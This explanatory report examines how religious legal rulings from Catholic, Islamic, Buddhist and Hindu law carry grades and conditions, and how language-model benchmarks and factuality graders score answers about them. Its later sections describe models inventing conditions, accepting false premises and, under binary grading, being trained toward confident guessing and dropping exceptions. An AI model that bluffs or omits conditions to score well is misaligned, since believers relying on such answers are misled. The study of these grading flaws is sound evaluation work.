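Catholic canon law, the Church's legal system, distinguishes between whether a sacrament is valid and whether it is licit. A canon lawyer explains in The Boston Pilot's *Why are SSPX confessions invalid?* that a sacrament is valid if it "works" and licit if the Church permits the circumstances in which it is celebrated. Muslim jurists draw a similar distinction when they call a prayer on usurped land sinful but valid.

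A 2026 dispute involved the Catholic distinction between illicit and invalid sacraments. On 1 July, bishops of the traditionalist Society of Saint Pius X (SSPX) consecrated four priests as bishops without the pope's mandate. Such a consecration brings automatic excommunication but still produces real bishops, according to The Boston Pilot's *Why is it a problem for the SSPX to ordain new bishops?* The next day, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office, warned Catholics about the society's priests. It declared that they administer the sacraments illicitly, and that the confessions they hear and the marriages they assist at are also invalid, according to the English text in ZENIT's *Vatican Explains Consequences of Excommunication of Lefebvrists, Including Invalidity of Sacraments* (2026).

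Masses celebrated by priests of the Society of Saint Pius X (SSPX) remain valid. A priest needs only ordination to celebrate the Eucharist, but he also needs an authorisation called a faculty to absolve sins or assist at a marriage (Gusik, 2026, *Vatican declares SSPX in schism*). If someone is in immediate danger of death, the Church's universal law lets anyone ever ordained a priest give absolution, even without a faculty.

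No one-word answer to "Are this society's sacraments valid?" is safe. If the answer is "yes", a Catholic may go to confession there and not receive valid absolution, and a couple may wrongly believe that the Church regards them as married. A Catholic who hears "no" may conclude that the society's Mass has no real Eucharist, or may turn away the only priest available at a deathbed. Both answers also omit that the Vatican urges Catholics to stay away from the society's services altogether.

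The correct answer about confession has also changed several times. Confessions to the society's priests were invalid after an earlier set of unauthorised consecrations in 1988, then became valid when Pope Francis granted the faculty for the Year of Mercy in 2015 and 2016 and later extended it. Catholic Culture's *SSPX claims Pope Francis’s authorizations on confessions, marriages still in force* (2026) reported that the society stood by his grants after the July note. Many canon lawyers also thought that only a papal act could revoke a pope's personal grant, according to The Pillar's *Leo signs DDF declaration invalidating SSPX sacraments* (2026). Pope Leo XIV provided that act by approving a declaration, published by the Dicastery on 1 December, which confirms that the grants have lapsed. The society's US district was still claiming the faculties on its website, according to The Dialog's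 *SSPX challenge to Vatican authority, ordination of bishops 'unfounded, inadmissible'*. A test written in the spring of 2026 with "valid" as its reference answer would now mark the Vatican's position wrong.

The society argued that a state of necessity justified the consecrations. The Vatican replied in its declaration *Gravis vulneris* (Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, 2026) that only the Holy See can judge whether necessity exists in such a case, and that it did not exist here. A summary that read "forbidden unless necessary" would leave out who decides. Under al-Nawawi's rule on impure medicine, by contrast, a patient with enough medical knowledge may judge the need personally.

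Some canon law comes close to a yes or no. The Pillar's *Bishops, schism, and the SSPX* points out that the rule against unauthorised consecrations depends on a single fact, whether there is a papal mandate, though coercion may complicate this. Penal rules, including the one on schism, ordinarily also require some inquiry into the offender's freedom, intention and knowledge. Under a 1996 Vatican note that the Dicastery has readopted, a layperson who occasionally attends services of the Society of Saint Pius X (SSPX) without sharing its rejection of papal authority has not formally joined the schism. A Catholic who heard only that "the society is in schism" might believe that one visit to a friend's chapel had excommunicated them.

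Invalidity can also spread from one sacrament to the next. In 2020 the Vatican ruled that baptisms performed with the words "We baptise you", instead of "I baptise you", are invalid. NZ Catholic's *Changing words in sacraments can make them invalid, dicastery warns* (2024) reports that some priests then discovered that their own ordinations were invalid, along with sacraments they had celebrated for others, because only a baptised person can validly receive the other sacraments. A layperson who uses water and the right words, and intends to baptise, performs a valid baptism even when only a priest or deacon may licitly do so. Whether the minister had permission therefore doesn't determine whether a baptism is valid.

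The Islamic scale would fit part of this system. Catholic teaching distinguishes precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels such as voluntary poverty, which are close to "recommended". But a grade cannot record whether a particular priest has a faculty, which is a power that an official grants and can withdraw. Likewise, a bishop may grant one couple a dispensation from certain obstacles to marriage, but another couple in identical circumstances cannot marry until they obtain their own. An Islamic concession, by contrast, is open to anyone who meets its conditions.

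### Buddhist and Hindu law

The Theravada Buddhist code for monks sorts offences by their consequences. A monk who intentionally kills a human being is expelled for life, while one who intentionally kills an animal must confess to another monk. Each rule also has non-offence clauses, which in these two cases exempt a monk who killed unintentionally or was insane.

The yes-or-no version of the ruling is that monks may not kill. A monk who knew only that might confess an offence after treading on an ant he hadn't seen, or believe that swatting a mosquito had ended his life as a monk. The Islamic scale would place the deliberate killing of a person and of an animal under "forbidden", with no way to record that only killing a person ends a monk's membership of the order. An answer also has to name the monastic code, since Chinese and Tibetan Buddhists have their own monastic traditions. *Three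 Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026) compares the texts of those traditions with the Theravada one.

Classical Hindu law has separate rules for times of distress, called *apad-dharma*. In the Laws of Manu, an ancient legal text built around a hierarchy of social classes, a Brahmin should live by teaching, performing sacrifices and accepting gifts. If that fails, he may take up a warrior's occupation, and if that fails too, he may farm or trade, though he may not sell certain goods, including meat and salt. A person who follows the rules for distress without being in distress earns no reward in the next world.

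Whether a Brahmin may trade therefore depends on whether it is a famine or a good year. Someone told simply "no" could starve, and someone told simply "yes" could lose the religious merit they were hoping for. The five grades could describe each case separately, but no single grade would fit trade for everybody, because it is the ordinary occupation of one class and an emergency measure for another.

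### Tests of language models on these traditions

No test of language models on Jewish or canon law from 2025 or 2026 appears to score grades or conditions separately. The closest for Jewish law is *LLM Semicha, Part I*, a small blog experiment by llmod that gave three models, since replaced by newer ones, part of one question from an Israeli rabbinic ordination exam. The question was why a forbidden item that will later become permitted, such as an egg laid on a festival, stays forbidden when it is mixed with permitted food. The answer depends on a condition, because the egg becomes permitted if people wait.

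The blogger marked each answer out of ten for its reasoning and its use of authorities. Claude Sonnet 3.5 received three points for getting the general idea right, but it misreported one authority's reasoning and cited another for a view the blogger could not find. DeepSeek R1 received no points, although the blogger called its explanation "broadly in the right direction". The sample is very small, but the two marks suggest that a ten-point scale alone does not settle how much credit a partly correct answer should get.

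*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) presents a benchmark of 120 scenarios for Christianity and tests 14 models on it. The benchmark uses its own scale, which ranks doctrines by how central they are. The Trinity is primary doctrine, baptism and ordination are secondary, and the end times are tertiary. A fourth category covers pastoral situations such as abuse or grief. Each category has its own scoring weights, and a panel of three judge models marks the answers. Chao also penalises models for flattening traditions, for example by treating the Catholic teaching on ordination as a matter of private opinion.

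This scale measures how firmly Christians should hold a belief, whereas the Islamic grades concern what a person should do. One of Chao's examples shows the difference. A user's Baptist grandmother and Catholic boyfriend disagree about whether his infant baptism was "real". Chao wants the model to represent both traditions accurately without picking a winner. For the Catholic side, an accurate answer also depends on facts about that baptism, including the words the minister used.

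Chao found that giving models structured instructions, including rules for telling the categories apart, raised their overall scores by about four points on average. Asking them to compare perspectives helped with secondary doctrine but could make results worse on primary doctrine and in urgent pastoral situations. The Interfaith Benchmark 1.0 from ICJS (2026), an institute for Islamic, Christian and Jewish studies, evaluates accuracy, tone, bias and support for constructive dialogue. A model could do well on tone and bias and still tell a Catholic only that a valid but illicit Mass is "valid".

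## How do factuality graders turn a ruling into right or wrong?

Researchers usually check a model's facts by comparing the whole answer with a reference answer, or by splitting it into short claims and checking each against a source. They developed both methods around plain facts such as names and dates. The ban on Friday trade shows how these methods handle a ruling with conditions and an exception. If someone asks a model whether selling goods during the call to Friday prayer is forbidden, the full answer for most jurists is that selling is forbidden from the second call for anyone who has to attend the prayer, that necessity lifts the ban, and that a sale made in breach of it is still valid.

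### Comparing the answer with a reference answer

This method is modeled on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in late 2024 (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). Each question had to have a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. For example, question writers had to ask "which city" rather than "where", because "where" allows several correct answers. A second person then answered each question independently, and the question stayed only if the two answers matched.

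The judge model returns one of three marks. An answer is "correct" if it fully contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference in any way, even if it hedges. An answer that leaves out part of the reference without contradicting it is "not attempted". The table illustrates these definitions with five possible answers about Friday trade.

| Model's answer | Mark if the reference is just "forbidden" | Mark if the reference is the full ruling |
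|---|---|---|
| It is forbidden. | Correct | Not attempted |
| It is forbidden for anyone who has to attend the prayer, but travellers may trade. | Correct, unless the judge model treats the exception as a contradiction | Not attempted |
| It depends on whether you have to attend the prayer. | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| It is forbidden, and the sale is void. | Correct | Incorrect |
| It is disliked. | Incorrect | Incorrect |

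With the short reference, a bare "forbidden" gets full marks, and so does an answer that wrongly adds that the sale is void. With the full reference, three different answers all count as "not attempted", including one that correctly states the ruling's grade and main condition.

Writing out the full ruling in the reference may not help, because Wei and colleagues also instruct the judge model to require only the part of the reference that the question asked for. The Friday question asks only whether selling is forbidden, so a judge model following this instruction could mark "it is forbidden" correct and ignore every condition in the reference.

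Under SimpleQA's grading instructions, a half-right answer earns no credit, whether it is marked incorrect or not attempted. One worked example asks for the names of Barack Obama's two daughters. "Malia" alone is incorrect, while an answer that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other daughter is not attempted. The instructions allow more leeway with numbers. If the reference is 120,000, the judge model should accept 115,000 but not 113,000. There is no similar rule for neighbouring terms on a verbal scale, because SimpleQA's questions rarely require it. If the reference were "forbidden" and a model gave the Hanafi grade *makruh tahrimi*, disliked to the degree of prohibition, the judge model would have to decide without guidance whether the two conflict.

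SimpleQA is still a reasonable test of what it covers. Wei and colleagues read 300 marked answers and disagreed with the judge model on only two. They estimated that about 3% of the questions had a defect, such as ambiguous wording or a second correct answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the questions, describes the original as an industry standard with some incorrect reference answers. Newer tests are also restricted to settled facts. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the questions that test a model's memory cover facts that are either static or tied to a date in the question. A question about the Indonesian vaccine fatwa, which permits the vaccine "at this time", would have to include the date to qualify.

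Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) have since applied SimpleQA's three marks to Islamic questions in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*. Their benchmark has 3,810 items in Arabic and English, about 26% of them on inheritance law and 17% on jurisprudence. They collected questions from existing datasets, including one of fatwas, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as short factual questions with one reference answer each. In a footnote, they acknowledge that many Islamic questions have several valid answers across the schools, and they leave disputed cases to future work.

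That is a reasonable way to get marks people can trust, but a model could score well on such a benchmark and still handle conditional rulings badly. Rewriting can also remove a ruling's conditions before any model is tested. If the rewritten reference is "forbidden" where the original fatwa had "forbidden unless necessary", no later step will recover the exception. Some Islamic benchmarks do require more than a matching label. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) penalises the omission of any essential element of the reference answer, and the judge model in *SAHM* also has to report whether an answer omits a condition that changes the ruling.

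### Splitting the answer into claims

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single mark for the whole is crude. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found such a mixture in 40% of individual sentences written by ChatGPT. They asked models for biographies, split each biography into "atomic facts", meaning short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every statement against Wikipedia. The score is a simple fraction:

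score = number of supported claims ÷ total number of claims

The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Human annotators did the original checking, and Min and colleagues then built an automated version whose scores came within two percentage points of the human ones.

Suppose a model gives the full answer about Friday trade. A program that splits it into claims might produce this list:

1. Selling during the call to Friday prayer is forbidden.
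2. The ban applies to people who have to attend the prayer.
3. Necessity lifts the ban.
4. The sale is valid.

The checker then checks each claim separately. Claim 1 has lost its condition and exception, so it is broader than the original ruling. A passage in a legal manual permitting travellers to trade could count as evidence against it. If the checker rejects claim 1 for that reason, a fully correct answer scores 75%. Claim 4 no longer specifies which sale is valid.

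If the checker accepts all four claims, the answer scores 100%, but so does an answer consisting only of "selling during the call to Friday prayer is forbidden". The formula measures precision, the share of a model's claims that hold up, but not recall, the share of the relevant facts that the model included. Min and colleagues point out that a model can raise its score by writing less. With rulings, the easiest things to leave out are the conditions. An answer that included all four parts but got the necessity exception wrong would score 75%, below the one-line answer.

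The formula also assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions hold fairly well there, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps them. The assumptions fit rulings poorly. A mistake about the grade would lower a model's score no more than a mistake about which of the two calls starts the ban, and an encyclopedia that covers four schools contains contradictory rulings by design.

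One part of the method suits religious law well, though. Min and colleagues check whether a source that the user trusts supports a claim, not whether the claim is true for everyone. A checker could therefore test "Shafi'is hold the sale valid" against a Shafi'i manual, and Hanbali disagreement would not affect the result.

### How often do claims lose their conditions?

Lost context has drawn a lot of attention from researchers who build these systems. *Molecular Facts* (2024) gives the example "All taxes must be paid by April 15", which needs the words "in the US", much like a ruling that is missing its school. Restoring context can also overload a claim, which makes it harder to find the part that is wrong. This happened in 1.7% to 9.6% of cases.

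In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) argue that missing context matters only if restoring it would change the verdict. In their example, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric vehicles, but the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might fail because he opposes regulation of healthcare. To measure the problem, they took claims that four methods had extracted from Microsoft Copilot's answers and wrote a second version of each with as much context as possible. They then searched for evidence for each version and compared the verdicts, which differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine.

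That is about one claim in eight. Some of the disagreements probably come from the searches, since the two versions could bring up different web pages. The answers also covered general topics, where claims may depend less on conditions than rulings do.

Medicine is a closer comparison, because medical advice is often conditional, as in "take this drug unless you have that illness". *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) started from 276 answers to medical questions, which earlier work had split into 5,755 claims that physicians had marked true or false. Annotators regrouped the claims into 2,524 "snippets" that kept linked clauses together. Language models then tried to identify falsehoods, once in the separate claims and once in the snippets.

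Iqbal and colleagues measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a checker catches more false claims and falls when it raises more false alarms. With GPT-5.4 as the checker, the snippets raised F1 from 0.359 to 0.427 overall. For causal and conditional chains, F1 rose from 0.304 to 0.387, the largest gain among the kinds of snippet that join several claims. About a quarter of that gain came from clearer wording, and the rest came from keeping the clauses together. However, weaker checkers sometimes did worse with automatically generated snippets, and the advantage could shrink or reverse when the checker also saw the whole answer.

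The same annotators judged every snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient in the question. The two labels differed for 124 snippets, or 4.9%. The patient-specific judgement seems to be harder, since the annotators agreed on it less often. Jurists make a similar distinction between a ruling on a type of act and a fatwa for one person.

Splitting an answer into claims can preserve its conditions. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers about animal health, manually checked 120 passages against the claims a program had made from them. It found problems in 11, mostly minor. Five slightly changed the meaning, and none left anything out. Prompts can also help. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) tells the model that extracts claims to keep any "if" or "when" inside the claim, as in "reduces X when taken with food". *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*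 (2026) has the model identify the relationships in a sentence before splitting it. With instructions like these, "selling is forbidden for anyone who has to attend the prayer" could remain a single claim.

Leaving everything in one claim causes a different error. As *CREDENCE* (2026) explains, if the evidence strongly supports two parts of a three-part claim, a checker may accept the whole claim even though the evidence contradicts the third. An answer that got the Friday ban and its exception right but called the sale void could pass. CREDENCE checks each part separately and rejects the whole claim if any part fails. This catches the error, but an answer with one wrong part gets the same final label as an answer with three.

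*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to avoid both problems by separating a base claim from its qualifiers but showing them to the checker together. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" is a base claim, and "in 2026" and "excluding overseas departments" are its qualifiers. The checker marks which of the three is wrong. On biographies written by ChatGPT, the resulting scores were closer to human scores than when one wrong qualifier made the whole claim count as wrong, with an average error of 0.082 against 0.092 for the main model tested. However, on short claims that came with their evidence, models did best overall when the claims were left whole. A one-sentence ruling may be more like those short claims than like a biography.

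### FiqhQA: a yes-or-no mark beside a three-level score

Atif and colleagues marked the same answers on both a binary scale and a finer one in their benchmark, FiqhQA (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence). They extracted rulings from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, an Arabic reference work that presents the positions of the four Sunni schools. The rulings cover prayer, fasting, purification, almsgiving, pilgrimage, and marriage and divorce. GPT-4o turned them into 120 questions, with a reference answer for each school, and translated everything into English. People checked and corrected the results. Across four schools and two languages, there are 960 question-answer pairs. The benchmark leaves out fatwas because they depend too much on the person asking.

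GPT-4o also served as the judge model. Its prompt contains the reference answer and the tested model's answer, but not the question or the name of the school. GPT-4o is instructed to assess how close the two answers are in meaning, and it returns a "yes" or "no" for correctness and a rating from 1 to 3. A 1 means that the answers contradict each other, a 2 that they partly agree and partly disagree, and a 3 that their meaning is identical.

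Those definitions don't clearly cover an answer that leaves out a ruling's conditions. Suppose the reference is the full Friday ruling and a model answers "it is forbidden". The two answers don't conflict, so a 2 doesn't quite fit, but their meaning isn't identical, so a 3 doesn't fit. In the paper's text, Atif and colleagues say a 2 also covers answers that are incomplete but point in the right direction. The judge model's prompt doesn't include that description.

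The question about the funeral prayer for an absent person has a similar difficulty. The Hanafi and Maliki reference answers are "not prescribed", followed by the reason the Prophet's own example doesn't apply. If a model answered that Hanafis consider the prayer disliked, invalid or forbidden, the judge model would have to decide whether that matches. An answer of only "not prescribed" would also fall short of identical meaning, because it omits the reason. Yet in a related experiment, Atif and colleagues told the models to leave out proofs from the Qur'an and the Prophet's practice.

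The marking also did not account for the differences in grade terms that Atif and colleagues acknowledge, so the judge model could treat *wajib* and *fard* as the same grade in a Hanafi answer. A model that added relevant information beyond the question, such as a true exception to the ruling, could get a 2 instead of the top rating of 3. Atif and colleagues concede that such answers arguably deserve full marks, since scholars who issue fatwas often add detail.

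Two people per language marked a sample of 96 answers to check the judge model. Atif and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. By a common convention, values of 0.8 or more are reliable, and values from 0.667 to 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

| Markers compared | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 0.82 | 0.69 |
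| People and GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| People and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.73 | 0.46 |

GPT-4o agreed with the human graders almost as well as they agreed with each other, which is about as much as can be expected of a judge model. In Arabic, however, agreement among the human graders was barely high enough to support tentative conclusions. GPT-4o was also one of the six models tested, so it graded its own answers to questions it had helped write. The human sample provides only slight protection against favouritism.

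### What the results look like if "partly right" counts

In English, 46% of GPT-4o's answers were fully right, 38% partly right and 17% wrong. In Arabic, the figures were 28%, 53% and 19%. Atif and colleagues conclude that the models are clearly less reliable in Arabic. This surprised them because the questions were originally in Arabic.

The size of that difference depends on how much credit a partly right answer gets. The table shows the scores of all six models, recomputed with partly right answers worth nothing, half a point and a full point. Figures are percentages of the maximum score, calculated from the rounded averages that were published.

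| Model | English, worth 0 | English, worth ½ | English, worth 1 | Arabic, worth 0 | Arabic, worth ½ | Arabic, worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46 | 65 | 84 | 28 | 54.5 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41 | 63 | 85 | 26 | 51.5 | 77 |
| Fanar | 37 | 56 | 75 | 28 | 52 | 76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 43.5 | 63 | 6 | 24 | 42 |
| Allam | 24 | 42 | 60 | 9 | 31.5 | 54 |
| Aya Expanse | 15 | 38 | 61 | 7 | 30.5 | 54 |

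If partly right answers are marked wrong, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 both score 18 points lower in Arabic than in English, and they seem to have the same problem. GPT-4o's gap shrinks to 10.5 points if partly right answers get half credit and to 3 points if they get full credit, because it was hardly more likely to be wrong in Arabic but much more likely to be only partly right. Gemma 2's gap grows slightly, to 21 points, because it gave many more wrong answers in Arabic.

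How partly right answers are marked can also change the ranking. In English, GPT-4o leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by five percentage points when partly right answers earn nothing, but Gemini leads by one when they earn full credit. The two models tie when a partly right answer counts as five sixths of a right one. One percentage point is about five of the 480 English answers, so this is no evidence that Gemini was better, but it does show that GPT-4o's lead depended on how partly right answers were marked.

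Other differences depend less on how partly right answers are counted. In English, 56% of GPT-4o's answers for the Hanafi school were fully right, compared with 37% for the Maliki school. Counting partly right answers as fully right narrows the gap from 19 points to 14. Atif and colleagues suspect the gap exists because the web has more Hanafi material.

The rating doesn't record why an answer was only partly right. A 2 could stand for a dropped condition, a wrong grade, an extra detail or a missing reason. A wrong grade would leave a believer worse off than an extra detail would, and giving every 2 the same value, whether zero, half or one, hides this difference. The line between partly and fully right is also least certain in Arabic, where the two human markers agreed less. GPT-4o's language gap depends almost entirely on that line.

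In a second experiment, which used yes-or-no marking, Atif and colleagues gave the models a tenth of the questions and told them to reply "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, or go to jail. Under the milder version of this prompt, GPT-4o still answered every English question, and about 56% of its answers were marked correct and 45% incorrect. In the main test, 84% had been at least partly right. If the answers were of similar quality in both tests, most of the partly right ones must have been marked incorrect. This is a guess, because the sample was only 48 answers and the prompt was different.

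All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, and four are small, with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The figures still show what a marking scheme does to a set of answers, but they can't be used to judge how accurately current models answer questions about Islamic law.

### What a binary mark teaches a model

Developers use graders' marks to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Only the score guides this process, so if "forbidden" and "forbidden unless necessary" both earn 1, training does not favour the second.

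Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that binary marks reward guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Guessing has the higher expected score however small the chance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used strict right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit at most. A developer who optimises a model for such tests will end up with one that guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

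Kalai and colleagues add that binary marks also give no credit for leaving out doubtful details or asking for clarification. Clarification matters a great deal for rulings, since someone who asks whether they may break their fast should probably first be asked, for example, whether they are travelling or ill. Atif and colleagues make the same point about financial questions, where a competent system would have to notice what the asker left out and request it. A test with a fixed reference answer gives a score of zero to any response that asks for the missing information.

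The argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is about whether to answer at all, but an invented example can extend it to conditions. Suppose the question is again about Friday trade, and the reference answer is "forbidden". A model assigns a 90% probability to that answer being right and an 80% probability to its version of the exception being right. Assume that the two probabilities are independent and that the judge model rejects any answer containing an error. The model can answer only "forbidden" or add the exception.

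| How the answer is marked | Average score for "forbidden" | Average score for "forbidden, unless..." |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong; the reference has no exception | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Share of claims that are supported | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Right or wrong; the reference requires the exception | 0 | 0.72 |

In the first row, mentioning the exception can only lower the score, which stays at 1 if the exception is right and falls to 0 if it is wrong. Even a model 99% sure of the exception would average 0.89 and score higher by leaving it out. Splitting the answer into claims reduces the penalty, but mentioning the exception still lowers the average whenever the model is less sure of it than of the ban.

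Real judge models are less strict than this. If the judge model caught only half of the false exceptions, the longer answer would average 0.81, still below 0.90. A judge model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a true exception as a contradiction of "forbidden", so even a complete and correct statement of the ruling may be marked wrong.

The third row shows that a binary mark can reward conditions if the reference answer contains them and the judge model requires them. But "forbidden" then gets the same zero as "permitted", so a model that has learned the right grade but not yet the exception gets no signal that it has improved.

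Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a penalty for wrong answers. This would discourage bluffing but would not help with this problem. If the reference lacks the exception and a wrong answer loses one point, the short answer in the example averages 0.80 and the longer one 0.44. The penalty makes mentioning the exception even riskier, and a correct exception still earns nothing.

Bhatia and colleagues used a judge model's score as a training reward for Islamic question answering, with 5,000 examples in Arabic and English. The judge scored answers for accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness, so the reward measured more than whether an answer was right or wrong. The completeness score could in principle reward a model for stating a condition, but the judge can reliably recognise a missing condition only if the reference answer includes it.

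## Do language models keep the grade and the conditions when they answer?

In the tests published so far, models often lose the conditions. When nine models from 2025 or earlier had to list the conditions of a ruling, the best one got about half the lists fully right. Most of the other answers were partly right. It is less clear whether models keep the grade, because no large test appears to score it separately.

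### A test built from 38 law books

*IslamicLegalBench* has 718 questions drawn from 38 works of Islamic law dating from the eighth to the twentieth century. They represent seven schools: the four Sunni schools, the Zahiris, the Twelver Shi'a and the Zaydi Shi'a. A law professor read the works and wrote 271 questions with answers, which the research team turned into 13 kinds of task.

Nine models answered in English from memory. Questions about rulings gave the book's title, author, school and page number, but not the text of the page. The team also preferred books that are scarce online, because models were less likely to have memorised them. This makes the test harder than most questions a believer would ask. Each model took the test twice, once with only the questions and once with worked examples in the prompt.

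| Task | Questions | Correct with examples, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Name a book's school | 49 | 27–92% |
| Name its author | 48 | 17–90% |
| Name its century | 49 | 22–88% |
| Say whether a book covers a topic (yes or no) | 267 | 79–98% |
| Say whether the author cites another jurist, and whom | 83 | 19–47% |
| State a maxim or an article of a legal code | 13 | 15–62% |
| List the conditions of a ruling | 34 | 9–47% |
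| Explain how two similar rules differ | 21 | 14–57% |
| Summarise what a legal code provides | 57 | 19–58% |
| Give the reason behind a ruling | 63 | 35–78% |
| Apply a rule to a new case | 12 | 25–58% |
| Compare positions across schools | 5 | 0–60% |
| Connect a case to a legal maxim | 17 | 47–82% |

The judge model, OpenAI's o3, marked each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or a refusal. A correct answer had every essential element of the reference answer, and harmless additions didn't count against it. A partly correct answer had only some of those elements, and an incorrect answer got the substance wrong. The judge model also flagged hallucinations, which included every incorrect answer and any partly correct answer that contained something invented.

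That rule defines hallucination too broadly, because a model that calls a recommended act obligatory gets the same flag as one that makes up a book. The published figures also don't always follow the rule. On legal maxims, with examples in the prompt, GPT-5 had four incorrect answers out of 17 but only one hallucination. The team concludes that models can discuss abstract principles with little hallucination, but the low figures for this task are partly due to inconsistent counting.

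GPT-5 came first overall, with 68% correct and 21% hallucinated. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, came last with 31% correct. These totals are plain averages of the 13 task scores, so the five questions that compare schools count as much as the 267 about topics. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score 77% and Llama 3.1 8B 51%.

### Yes-or-no questions and lists of conditions

The models' scores differed most between answering yes-or-no questions and listing conditions. One yes-or-no question is whether al-Quduri's manual of Hanafi law covers a buyer's option to return defective goods. With examples in the prompt, the models got 79 to 98% of such questions right, but only 9 to 47% of the lists of conditions. The best result on conditions was 56%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples.

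The tasks can't show that models know the rulings but forget the conditions. The yes-or-no questions are about what a book contains, not whether an act is permitted, so no model had to state a ruling in one task and its conditions in the other.

The yes-or-no scores are also suspiciously high. The number of questions (267) is close to the number of entries the professor took from the books (271), so most of the questions probably concern topics that the books cover. If so, a model could do very well by always answering "yes". Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, came first on this task with 98%, yet it scored only 21% on questions about who wrote the books. Its yes-or-no score was 79% without examples, so it may have learned from them that "yes" is usually right.

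The three models with the highest yes-or-no scores all did worse than average on conditions. A good score on yes-or-no questions about Islamic law is therefore poor evidence that a model knows the conditions.

The main difficulty may be remembering exactly what a particular book says, though, rather than handling conditions. Another task also requires this kind of recall: the model has to say whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion and, if so, whose. Scores ranged from 19 to 47%, about as low as for conditions. The research team similarly argues that models can reason about general principles but fill in plausible details when their training data didn't include the text.

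One of the team's examples suggests that a model can keep a single condition. The question, on al-Quduri's manual, was why people may not sell a debt for a debt and when they may. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the reasons and the condition, which is that one side of the exchange must change hands immediately, and got full marks. A condition that follows from the reason for the ruling may be easier to reproduce than a complete list.

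The sample of conditions is also small, with 34 questions, so each one is worth almost three percentage points. GPT-5's 16 correct lists are consistent with a true success rate between about 31% and 63%. When the prompt included examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct lists fell from 19 to 13 and Grok-4's from 18 to 11, but these drops may be partly due to chance.

Six of the 34 are trick questions that contain a false condition. One states that a marriage is valid only with four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three are present. The book requires two men, or one man and two women, so the model should correct the question before answering it. Models accepted from 8% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 86% (GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI) of the benchmark's 51 trick questions. But 45 of the 51 contain a false school, author or date instead, so these rates are weak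 evidence of how often a model would accept a false condition from a user.

### Missing conditions and invented ones

The table shows how each model's 34 answers on conditions divide in the run with examples, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Model | Correct | Partly correct, nothing invented | Partly correct, something invented | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
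| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Grok-4 | 11 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 7 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 7 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| All nine | 81 | 46 | 96 | 82 |

Llama 3.1 8B also gave the only refusal in 306 answers. Models that got about a quarter of the lists right almost never answered "I don't know."

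Nearly half of all the answers, 142, were partly correct. All of these missed or garbled something essential, since the marking rules reserve that mark for such answers, and 96 also contained something invented. Incomplete lists were thus more common than invented conditions among these answers, but the two usually occurred together. The 82 incorrect answers can't be divided this way because each counts as a hallucination, whatever the mistake was.

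"Invented" here also means only that the judge model didn't find a condition in the reference, which comes from one passage of one book. If a jurist states a further condition on another page, the judge model may flag it as invented when an answer mentions it.

Leaving out a condition and inventing one cause different harms. Someone who doesn't know that a contract needs a fixed delivery date may sign an invalid one. An invented condition may put people to needless trouble or make them wrongly think that an existing contract is void. A partly correct answer gets the same mark whether it omits a condition or invents one.

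As with FiqhQA, the results depend heavily on how much credit a partly correct answer gets. The nine models average 26% on conditions if it gets none and 73% if it gets full credit. With full credit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also moves ahead of GPT-5 by one answer. Among the open models other than DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick gains the most from full credit, since more than half of its answers were partly correct.

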